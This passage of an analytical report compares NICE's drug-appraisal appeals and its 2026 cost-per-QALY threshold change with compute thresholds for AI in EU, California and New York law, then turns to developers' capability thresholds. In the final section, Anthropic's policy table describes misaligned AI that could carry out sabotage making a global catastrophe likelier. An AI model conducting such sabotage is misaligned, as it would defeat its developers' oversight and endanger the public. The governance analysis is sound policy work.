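### Eisai's earlier case in the Court of Appeal

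A panel's decision is final within NICE, so the only remaining challenge is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A company must apply to the High Court within three months of the final guidance.

Eisai had already taken NICE to court over an older Alzheimer's drug, donepezil. In 2006 NICE restricted the drug to people with moderate disease. The committee had relied on an economic model in a spreadsheet, but NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy, so the company could not change an assumption and run the model again. Eisai complained to NICE's appeal panel and then to the High Court, and lost on this point both times.

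In *R (Eisai Ltd) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), the Court of Appeal decided that fairness required NICE to release the working version of its model. Consultation is fair only if people know enough to respond intelligently, and the model was central to the decision. NICE argued that it had already disclosed a lot and that releasing the model would take time and money. The judges accepted that NICE was unusually open, but thought its openness made this one exception harder to justify. They did not consider the extra time and expense a good enough reason to withhold the model.

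If Eisai's analysts had been given a read-only copy of the model for the invented drug, they could have seen the ICER of £25,000 and the gain of 1.2 QALYs behind it. But they could not have found out how far the ICER moves when the benefit fades a year earlier, or whether a formula goes wrong at extreme values, without running the model themselves.

The judges did not decide whether donepezil was worth its price. NICE released the model, consulted again and kept the restriction in 2009. It recommended the drug for mild disease only in 2011, after a new review with more evidence and a different model. The lasting change was to procedure, as NICE began to give consultees working models in confidence.

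The dispute about infusion costs raised much the same issue 18 years later. Eisai had the explanation this time, but not for long enough to test it, and a right to see the calculations is of little use to a company that receives them only a few days before the decision.

### Delay, narrow grounds and who can appeal

Appeals can take far longer than NICE intends. NICE aims to hold hearings within eight weeks of the deadline for appealing, but the hearings over the Alzheimer's drugs took place more than six months after the deadline of 3 July 2025. The committee did not meet again until a year after the deadline. By then NICE had raised its cost-effectiveness threshold, and one of the two companies expected the committee to apply the new one, so the delay may have helped the drugs' chances.

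The committee could have avoided the dispute over infusion costs by postponing its third meeting by a few weeks, though the disagreement about carers would probably have led to an appeal anyway. Delay does most harm when someone appeals against an approval, because patients then wait for a drug that the committee has already judged worth paying for. NICE introduced the five-day notice rule to shorten that wait.

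Because the grounds for appeal are narrow, a committee's decision can be wrong and still be impossible to overturn. A company might have the better argument about a survival curve and lose because the committee's choice was also defensible. But widening the grounds would not necessarily produce better answers. The five-person panel would have to settle in a day or so what the committee and its assessors had studied for months, and companies would have reason to appeal almost every refusal. Even on the narrow grounds, the panel found against NICE on carers.

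Deciding who can appeal is harder. Nobody can identify the patients who lose care when the NHS pays for an expensive drug. They might be people who wait longer for a hip operation or never see a mental health nurse. They have as much at stake as the patients who would take the drug, but no charity represents them as a group, and they would have trouble proving that a particular recommendation harmed them.

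Some consultees can speak for these patients indirectly. NHS England, the local NHS boards and the Department of Health and Social Care all have a reason to protect the budget, and any of them could appeal against an approval. The committee is also supposed to consider these patients. At the donanemab hearing, one member said the committee was reluctant to accept a higher ICER without clear evidence because it had to consider how a wrong decision would affect other people's health.

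But the committee's concern for these patients does not give them a way to challenge its decisions. More than three-quarters of the appeals in NICE's count were against guidance that did not recommend the treatment, and some of the rest may have come from companies that wanted a wider approval. A committee that expects a challenge when it refuses a drug, but hardly ever when it approves one, has a reason to be more careful about refusals. The notice rule adds to this imbalance by giving less time to anyone who thinks NICE has approved too much.

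AI regulation could easily develop the same imbalance. European law lets a developer contest its model's classification, while the people whom a wrongly cleared model might harm are as hard to identify in advance as the patients who lose care. For NICE, a partial remedy would be to give a public body the duty to examine approvals and the right to appeal against them on those patients' behalf. The regulations might already allow such appeals, because "person aggrieved" is broader than NICE's list of consultees.

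## Who sets NICE's price per year of health: the change of 2026

For more than 20 years NICE judged value for money against a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000. The British government had agreed to the increase in a trade deal with the United States, and changed the law so that ministers could order NICE to apply it.

### Where the old range came from

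In its early years NICE said it had no fixed limit, partly because there was no evidence on which to base one. But in 2001 its chairman, Michael Rawlins, reported that the treatments it had recommended in its first year generally cost £30,000 per QALY or less. *Searching for cost effectiveness thresholds in the NHS* traces the official range to such informal judgements by NICE's committees, and concludes that the range had "no firm basis in evidence or theory".

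Past decisions show what committees were willing to pay, but not what the NHS gave up.

The range also stayed the same in cash while other prices rose, so it became stricter in real terms every year. NICE partly offset this with exceptions. It estimates that its special rules for curative treatments let the NHS pay about 10% more for them on average. For ultra-rare diseases, the NHS can pay up to ten times the standard price.

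### The York estimate

Economists at the University of York tried to measure what the NHS gives up, with funding from the Medical Research Council. Their leader, Karl Claxton, had sat on NICE's appraisal committee. Claxton, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, compared primary care trusts, the local bodies that then bought health care for their areas. The calculation had three main steps:

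1. Estimate how a trust's spending on each of 23 categories of care changes when its total budget rises or falls slightly.
2. Estimate how spending in a category affects deaths from the diseases it covers. A simple comparison would mislead, because areas with sicker people get more money and also have more deaths, so the analysis has to adjust for need.
3. Convert the change in deaths into QALYs, including effects on quality of life.

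The central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008 and deaths from 2008 to 2010. The team estimated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 97% probability that it was below £30,000. If the central estimate is right, other patients lost about 1.5 QALYs for each QALY that NICE bought at £20,000, and about 2.3 for each one it bought at £30,000.

The main criticism came from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation that receives funding from the drug industry's trade association. One of the York study's authors worked there. In *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, Barnsley and colleagues (2013) called an earlier version of the study complex and impressive. They agreed that the threshold should equal what the NHS gives up to fund a QALY, but disputed the figure. OHE (2015) later argued that a shortage of data had forced the York team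 to make many strong assumptions.

This matters, for example, in the step from deaths to QALYs. Official records show how many people in an area died of a disease, but not how much pain or depression the survivors had. Deaths may be a reasonable guide to the effect of spending on cancer care, but they are a poor guide for arthritis, which kills few people.

Claxton and colleagues thought their estimate was, if anything, too high. Later estimates from the same group range from about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY, but they use much of the same approach, so they are weak evidence against the critics. Still, the health department uses a similar figure, £15,000 per QALY, to assess its own policies, yet it has now told NICE to approve drugs at around twice that price.

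### How the range became part of a trade deal

The two governments announced their deal on 1 December 2025. On the same day NICE (2025) said it would apply the new range as soon as it had the legal power. Eight days later the government opened a consultation on whether ministers should be able to set the threshold, but not on what the threshold should be.

The Office of the US Trade Representative later published the full text as *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026). In it, Britain promises to pay 25% more for new medicines, after discounts, and lists the higher NICE range as one way to do so. The extra £5,000 raises the bottom of the old range by 25% and the top by 17%. Britain also promises to double the share of national income it spends on new medicines, from 0.3% in 2026 to 0.6% by 2036. In return, British medicines avoid new American tariffs until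 January 2029, provided that the major British drug companies keep to separate agreements with the US government.

The arrangement also requires Britain to prevent larger discounts from cancelling out the price rise, and it explicitly mentions managed access agreements. It does not forbid the low temporary prices that those agreements rely on, but it may make bigger reductions harder to request. Ministers from both countries will review progress every year, and either side can leave with six months' notice.

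The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises the consultation's 203 responses. The clearest result was that 76% opposed letting NICE skip consultation on changes that ministers order. The 57% who disagreed that the new power should cover only the standard threshold included both people who wanted ministers to have no power at all and companies that wanted the power to go further. Some respondents wanted ministers to control the discount rate too.

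The government went ahead, calling the threshold "a matter of public policy". It said NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number that was for ministers to choose, but could still consult on how to introduce it. The power covers the thresholds for technology appraisals and for highly specialised treatments, though ministers have so far left the threshold for highly specialised treatments unchanged.

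NICE applied the new range to appraisals already under way. It had paused any appraisal where the committee would have refused the drug under the old range but might accept it under the new one. It did not reopen earlier refusals.

### What the change could cost other patients

NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or indications (uses of a medicine) a year, on top of about 70. In September 2026 it approved Enhertu for a type of breast cancer after a two-year delay. The industry's trade association estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*), but that figure leaves out patients who lose care elsewhere.

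NICE already recommended most of the medicines it evaluated, so much of the extra money is likely to go on higher prices for drugs it would have approved anyway. A drug that gains 1.2 QALYs could add at most £36,000 per patient to NHS costs at the top of the old range, and can add up to £42,000 at the top of the new one. A company that would have accepted the lower figure now has an incentive to ask for more.

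In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimate the harm from the whole deal, but not how much of it comes from the threshold. If Britain meets its spending targets and the NHS gets no new money to pay for them, they estimate that the English NHS would divert £44.7 billion from other care by the end of 2036, leading to about 229,000 additional deaths. Claxton also led the York study, and the new estimate relies on the same line of research.

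A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the estimate counts the health lost elsewhere but none of the health that the medicines produce. The estimate also leaves out the fall in price, often more than 90%, when a patent expires. Without the deal, companies might have launched drugs in Britain later or not at all. The reply applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

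The pay comparison is a good argument against treating the 229,000 as a forecast. It does not show that the deal leaves other patients unharmed, since a pay rise funded from the NHS's existing budget also takes money from other care.

For a rough estimate of the net effect on health, suppose the whole £44.7 billion bought QALYs at £30,000 each. Patients taking the drugs would gain about 1.5 million QALYs, while other patients would lose about 3 million at the health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY. The Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement* (2026) likewise says that new branded medicines produce about half as much health as spending the money on existing services. The net loss would be larger if much of the money only raised prices, and smaller if the NHS managed to cut its least useful services first.

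None of this includes benefits outside health. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in 2025, citting frustration over medicine prices, and announced £300 million of British investment after the deal. Ministers may reasonably care about such investment, but the public can't see how they weighed it against the harm to patients, because the government has not published its impact assessment.

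The government puts the cost at about £1 billion over the current spending period. It has kept its assessment secret, saying that release could harm policy development, international relations and commercial interests. Pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, to investigate. When NICE withheld a working model from Eisai in a decision about one drug, the Court of Appeal found the procedure unfair. The analysis the government is withholding concerns a change to the standard for every new drug.

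### Should ministers set the threshold?

The argument for letting ministers set the price is that they decide how much to spend on health and answer to voters for it. An appointed committee has no special authority to choose between new drugs, more nurses and lower taxes. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, accepted this when the government announced the change. The old arrangement was not very democratic either, since the range had grown out of committees' habits.

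Opponents fear that companies and foreign governments will put pressure on whoever sets the threshold, and ministers, unlike NICE, have tariffs to negotiate. In New Statesman's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026), the campaigner Nick Dearden points to drug companies' threats to close their British operations. He also recalls that a minister assured Parliament in August 2025 that NHS medicine prices would "never be on the table". Less than four months later, the government announced a deal that raised them.

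The deal is strong evidence for this worry because it includes the new range. It also provides for a working group of government and industry to consider different QALY thresholds for different medicines, so more bargaining may follow.

However, a government can be the right body to choose a threshold and still choose it badly. Part of the choice is a factual question about how much health the NHS loses when it spends £1 million on a drug, which economists can try to estimate and which does not depend on who is in power. Whether to accept some of that loss for the sake of exports or future medicines is a political question. Ministers could have published an estimate of what a QALY costs elsewhere in the NHS, then explained why they were willing to pay more for new drugs. Instead they announced a single range that did not separate the factual estimate from the political judgment.

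OHE supports a formal way for ministers to change the threshold, but asks in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* whether any evidence lay behind the new figures. It wants future changes to follow a predictable process, with independent expert advice and a clearly stated aim for each one.

### Challenges in Parliament and the courts

Ministers made the change through regulations that become law unless Parliament objects in time. They signed the regulations on 2 March 2026, and the change took effect on 24 March. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) records warnings from two committees. A House of Lords committee said the government had given too little information to make the policy's aims and implementation clear. In April a committee of both Houses reported an "unusual or unexpected use of the enabling power", which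 is the power to make regulations that the parent Act gives ministers.

By then the regulations were in force. Members of both Houses had tabled motions against them, but the objection period ended on 27 April and the motions lapsed two days later, when the parliamentary session ended. In June, 18 MPs signed a new motion to revoke the regulations.

Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Dearden's Global Justice Now, also filed a claim for judicial review, which they announced on 3 June in Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026). They argue that ministers used regulations to alter what Parliament intended in the Act that established NICE's role and independence. By late November the groups had not announced whether a judge would let the claim proceed. The joint committee's report may help them, but it is not a finding that the regulations are unlawful.

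### Ministers set the line, committees judge the drugs

NICE's committees still decide whether to approve a particular drug, and the new power does not let a minister tell them to approve one. NICE has kept the principle that committees must consider the care that other patients will lose. Dividing decisions between ministers and committees makes it clearer who is responsible when people disagree. A company can appeal to NICE if it thinks a committee has misread its trial, and a voter who thinks the NHS pays too much for a QALY can blame the government.

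The government says NICE remains in charge of its other methods, but the trade deal also commits Britain to adopting the newer, five-level EQ-5D questionnaire. NICE plans to introduce it with a new set of values for states of health. Cross and colleagues say this will make NICE count more QALYs for the same benefit. If a drug's measured gain rises by 10%, the company can charge 10% more at the same threshold. Anyone who controls how NICE measures a QALY therefore also has some control over the price of a QALY.

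Another weakness is that the government could change the threshold while cases were pending. NICE had paused some appraisals to wait for the new range, so people could tell which drugs stood to gain before ministers issued the order. Patients were waiting for those drugs, which was a good reason to avoid further delay, but changing a threshold at such a time lets a government help a particular company without interfering in the committee's work. Ministers could help an AI developer in the same way if they could raise a threshold while its model was under review. Applying each change only to models submitted afterwards would prevent this, but reviewers would then have to judge some models by a threshold that the government no longer thought right.

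## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union, California and New York all define their legal thresholds for AI by training compute. The European threshold is 10^25 operations (FLOP), and both American states use 10^26, which is ten times higher. A developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers and reporting serious incidents, but none of these laws bans a model for crossing it.

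### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate the count before training starts with a rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, often parts of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

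A model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens is below both lines:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24

One of 400 billion parameters, trained on the same data, is above the European line only:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

With this much data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the American line. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only that part.)

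A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. Suppose the larger model's developer ran 16,000 chips for 65 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averaged 40% of that speed:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (65 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them may point to a false declaration. It also warns that no standard method exists for measuring compute across different kinds of model.

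### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 operations as one sign that a model belongs in this group. The much higher threshold of 10^25 operations identifies a smaller group "with systemic risk", whose developers must also test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

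Under the EU AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

The compute threshold therefore mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The developer of a model above it must show that the model is harmless enough to be an exception, while the Commission must show that a model below it belongs in the same group as those above. NICE's cost-effectiveness range similarly changes what a committee has to explain.

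### How a developer can contest the classification

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer will usually know early, because a company that has reserved 16,000 chips for two months has already calculated how much compute it will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the Act's preamble gives this kind of advance planning as the reason for the rule.

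Early notice has a drawback, because the Commission can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit the computing resources, again after training, and again when the model is finished.

With its notification, the developer can argue for an exception by showing that "due to its specific characteristics" the model presents no systemic risk, even though it meets the condition. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model remains classified as one with systemic risk. Article 52 gives no example of a successful argument and sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

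The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists among them the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. The annex also covers performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and how widely people use the model.

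People whom an unclassified model might harm can't contest its status themselves, but the scientific panel can issue an alert on their behalf. Patients who lose care when NICE approves an expensive drug have no similar panel to act for them.

Once six months have passed since the Commission designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A reassessment is therefore closer to a review of NICE guidance than to a NICE appeal, which allows no new evidence. Article 52 offers reassessment only to developers of designated models, not to a developer whose argument for an exception has failed, though that developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the rejection.

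The Commission hears the argument for an exception, makes the designation and later reassesses it. Article 52 provides no equivalent of NICE's mostly independent appeal panel, so a developer who thinks the Commission has misjudged the evidence has to persuade the Commission or go to court.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires such a change when technical progress makes it necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art".

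### What Europe has done with these powers

The duties for developers began in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

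The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There is no public sign that anyone has used the more contentious parts of the procedure. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a designation, accepted an exception, reassessed a model or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires.

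Without the list, outsiders can't tell which models the Commission has accepted as above the threshold, or whether it was right. NICE publishes its reasons for every drug, even when it keeps the price secret. The Act allows the Commission to protect trade secrets, but a model's name is rarely secret once people can buy access to it.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism in Europe that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would leave developers free to choose but make their choices obvious. NICE's reference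 case goes further, since it fixes many of the choices and requires companies to justify any departure.

### The American line

The 10^26 figure first appeared in American policy in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. According to EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds*, the order set a threshold of 10^26 for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above these thresholds had to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the United States has had no federal compute threshold of this kind since.

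California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training after the original run). Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when releasing it. Most of the demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

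These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law leaves each developer to set its own capability thresholds, so the compute threshold mainly determines which developers must set and publish them.

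New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model and a large developer as California does. New York is stricter on some points, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident when California normally gives them 15 days. New York's fines are small compared with Europe's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

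| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Can a model below the line come under the rules? | Yes, by designation | No | No |
| Can a developer argue for an exception? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission, subject to objection | The state legislature | The state legislature |

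An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust which companies it covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies, and align the definitions with any federal one as far as this fits the law's purposes.

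The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, while a test of what a model can do would do poorly on each. The criteria therefore favour keeping a compute threshold even if compute becomes a worse guide to danger.

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law. It can also write rules to implement the law, but the law does not expressly allow it to change the compute threshold.

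Congress could override both state laws. A June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A September Senate draft would also override state laws, but in return it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

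Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differences between states to outlast November's elections, but they think a federal standard is possible once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that the 10^25 line is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. This is a reason to set a high line, but it does not explain why the line is at 10^25 and not, say, three times higher.

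Erben and colleagues worked closely with Commission staff, but even they wrote only that the threshold was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the best at the time of drafting. The Commission does not seem to have published a calculation behind the exact figure.

Most of the documented consultation with outside scientists came after the Council and Parliament reached their final agreement on the Act in December 2023. The Joint Research Centre had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began its study of the general-purpose rules, with two outside experts, only after that agreement. It then ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool worked on how to classify models and contributed to the Commission's guidelines, on which the Commission also consulted the public (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The York estimate likewise came years after NICE adopted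 its old price range.

The American record contains just as little explanation. Biden's order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. California's legislature used the same number in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill also required a training cost of more than $100 million, and a new state body would have reset the compute figure from 2027.

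The California Legislature recorded the reasoning of SB 53's author, who said that companies at 10^26 operations were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. He cited an expert report commissioned by the governor to support letting the state adjust the bill's scope, but not to support the 10^26 figure.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's definition. The change benefits developers, who would rather deal with one definition than two.

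These reasons are about which companies the law should cover. None of the documents connects 10^25 or 10^26 to a probability of harm, so anyone who thinks a threshold is misplaced has no official risk estimate to dispute.

### The case for compute as an early filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the most developed argument for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the Commission's study. They think compute is currently the best first filter, partly because outsiders can verify it. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small companies. Heim also co-wrote the Commission's study with three others, so the two papers don't count as independent support.

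There is good evidence that compute predicts general ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which models with larger training runs tended to predict the next token more accurately. But they add that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks, and does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

A compute threshold is limited because legislators need to know about specific abilities, such as whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. The number of operations used to train a model mostly indicates how capable it is likely to be in general.

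### Better algorithms, distillation and computation at the time of use

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. An ability that first appears in the 400-billion-parameter model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would take 1.2 × 10^25 a year later and 4 × 10^24 the year after that. After two years, a developer could build a model with the same ability and stay below the European threshold.

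In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. According to DeepSeek, the underlying model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went into the later training that improved its reasoning, which would bring the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. That is less than half the European threshold and about 4% of the American one.

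Distillation makes the count even harder to interpret. A developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, which picks up some of the large model's ability at much lower cost. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total depends on what the regulator includes:

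| What counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus writing the text | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus training the large model | 4.6 × 10^25 |

Only the last total exceeds the European threshold. The Act's preamble counts computation meant to improve a model before its release, so it is arguable whether the large model's original training counts. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly contributes to the finished model's parameters, with specific exceptions, but they expect any definition to encourage developers to design around it.

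New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, had a separate criterion for distilled models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment removed that criterion, which made New York's definition match California's but widened a gap in the coverage of distilled models that DeepSeek had recently drawn attention to.

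The third difficulty is that a count of training computation excludes computation at the time of use. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before answering. The same model uses about 100 times as much computation when it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning as when it writes 200, and may do far better on a hard question.

The AI company Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in how they are regulated, but the DeepSeek figures support at least the related claim that less compute does not guarantee less capability. The think tank CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that rules based on compute could lock in particular technologies and business models.

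### How well the defenders' replies hold up

Defenders reply that frontier companies have so far used their efficiency gains to build bigger models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, so the most advanced models should stay above a fixed threshold. Long reasoning also works best in models that are already capable, and developers still usually get such models through extensive training. Both points support using a threshold to find the leading models, but not to catch a company a year or two behind that reproduces a dangerous ability with less compute.

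For that case, Erben and colleagues rely on the other route in the European law. They argue that the compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect because the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses. This is a good answer in Europe, provided the Commission notices the model and has the staff to assess it. It doesn't help in California or New York, where a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is outside the law whatever it can do.

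Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly, by combining the results of many benchmarks into a small number of general scores and comparing each new model with the leaders. This would catch an efficient model like R1. But a model must be trained before anyone can test it, and careless testing can make it look weaker than it is. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, notes that models soon reach the top of existing benchmarks and that testers have no standard approach. It proposes keeping the compute threshold for now and adding capability as an optional alternative.

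### Should the number go up or down?

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission had not taken this advice by late 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act from July, also left the threshold unchanged.

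Whether they are right depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise as training runs grow. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a threshold of 10^25 would rise to about 9 × 10^26 after three years. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. At the earlier illustrative rate, with the compute needed falling to a third each year, it would drop from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 over the same period, more than 2,000 times lower than the rising threshold.

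The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as those models improve. But a model doesn't become safer because a rival has released a better one. It may become less of a concern if people build defences in the meantime, which Erben and colleagues mention as another reason to raise the threshold, but regulators would have to check that for each danger separately.

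## How AI laboratories decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Anyone with a developer's figures can work out whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations. It is much harder to tell whether the finished model could help a chemistry graduate make a weapon. California and New York use compute to identify the largest developers, but leave each developer to write its own capability thresholds and judge its own models.

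Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before either state passed its law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revealed a good deal about how it made some of its determinations, one of which relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four capability thresholds:

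| Threshold | What the AI system could do |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
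| Automated research and development | Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself |

(A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.)

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. Under most of them, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Earlier versions of its policy listed specific controls, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

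The threshold for automated research is the most precise, and for now Anthropic tests it only on AI research. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers the threshold crossed if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

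Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year:

Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

Double pace: 9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic progress must account for the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of such progress (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year.

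In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour it takes to speed up algorithmic progress. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra assumes that researchers' time and the computers they use for experiments matter equally. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without extra computers would then take about nine times as much research labour. On the same assumption, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by only 1.2. Staff can therefore find a model extremely useful while the company is still far from the threshold.

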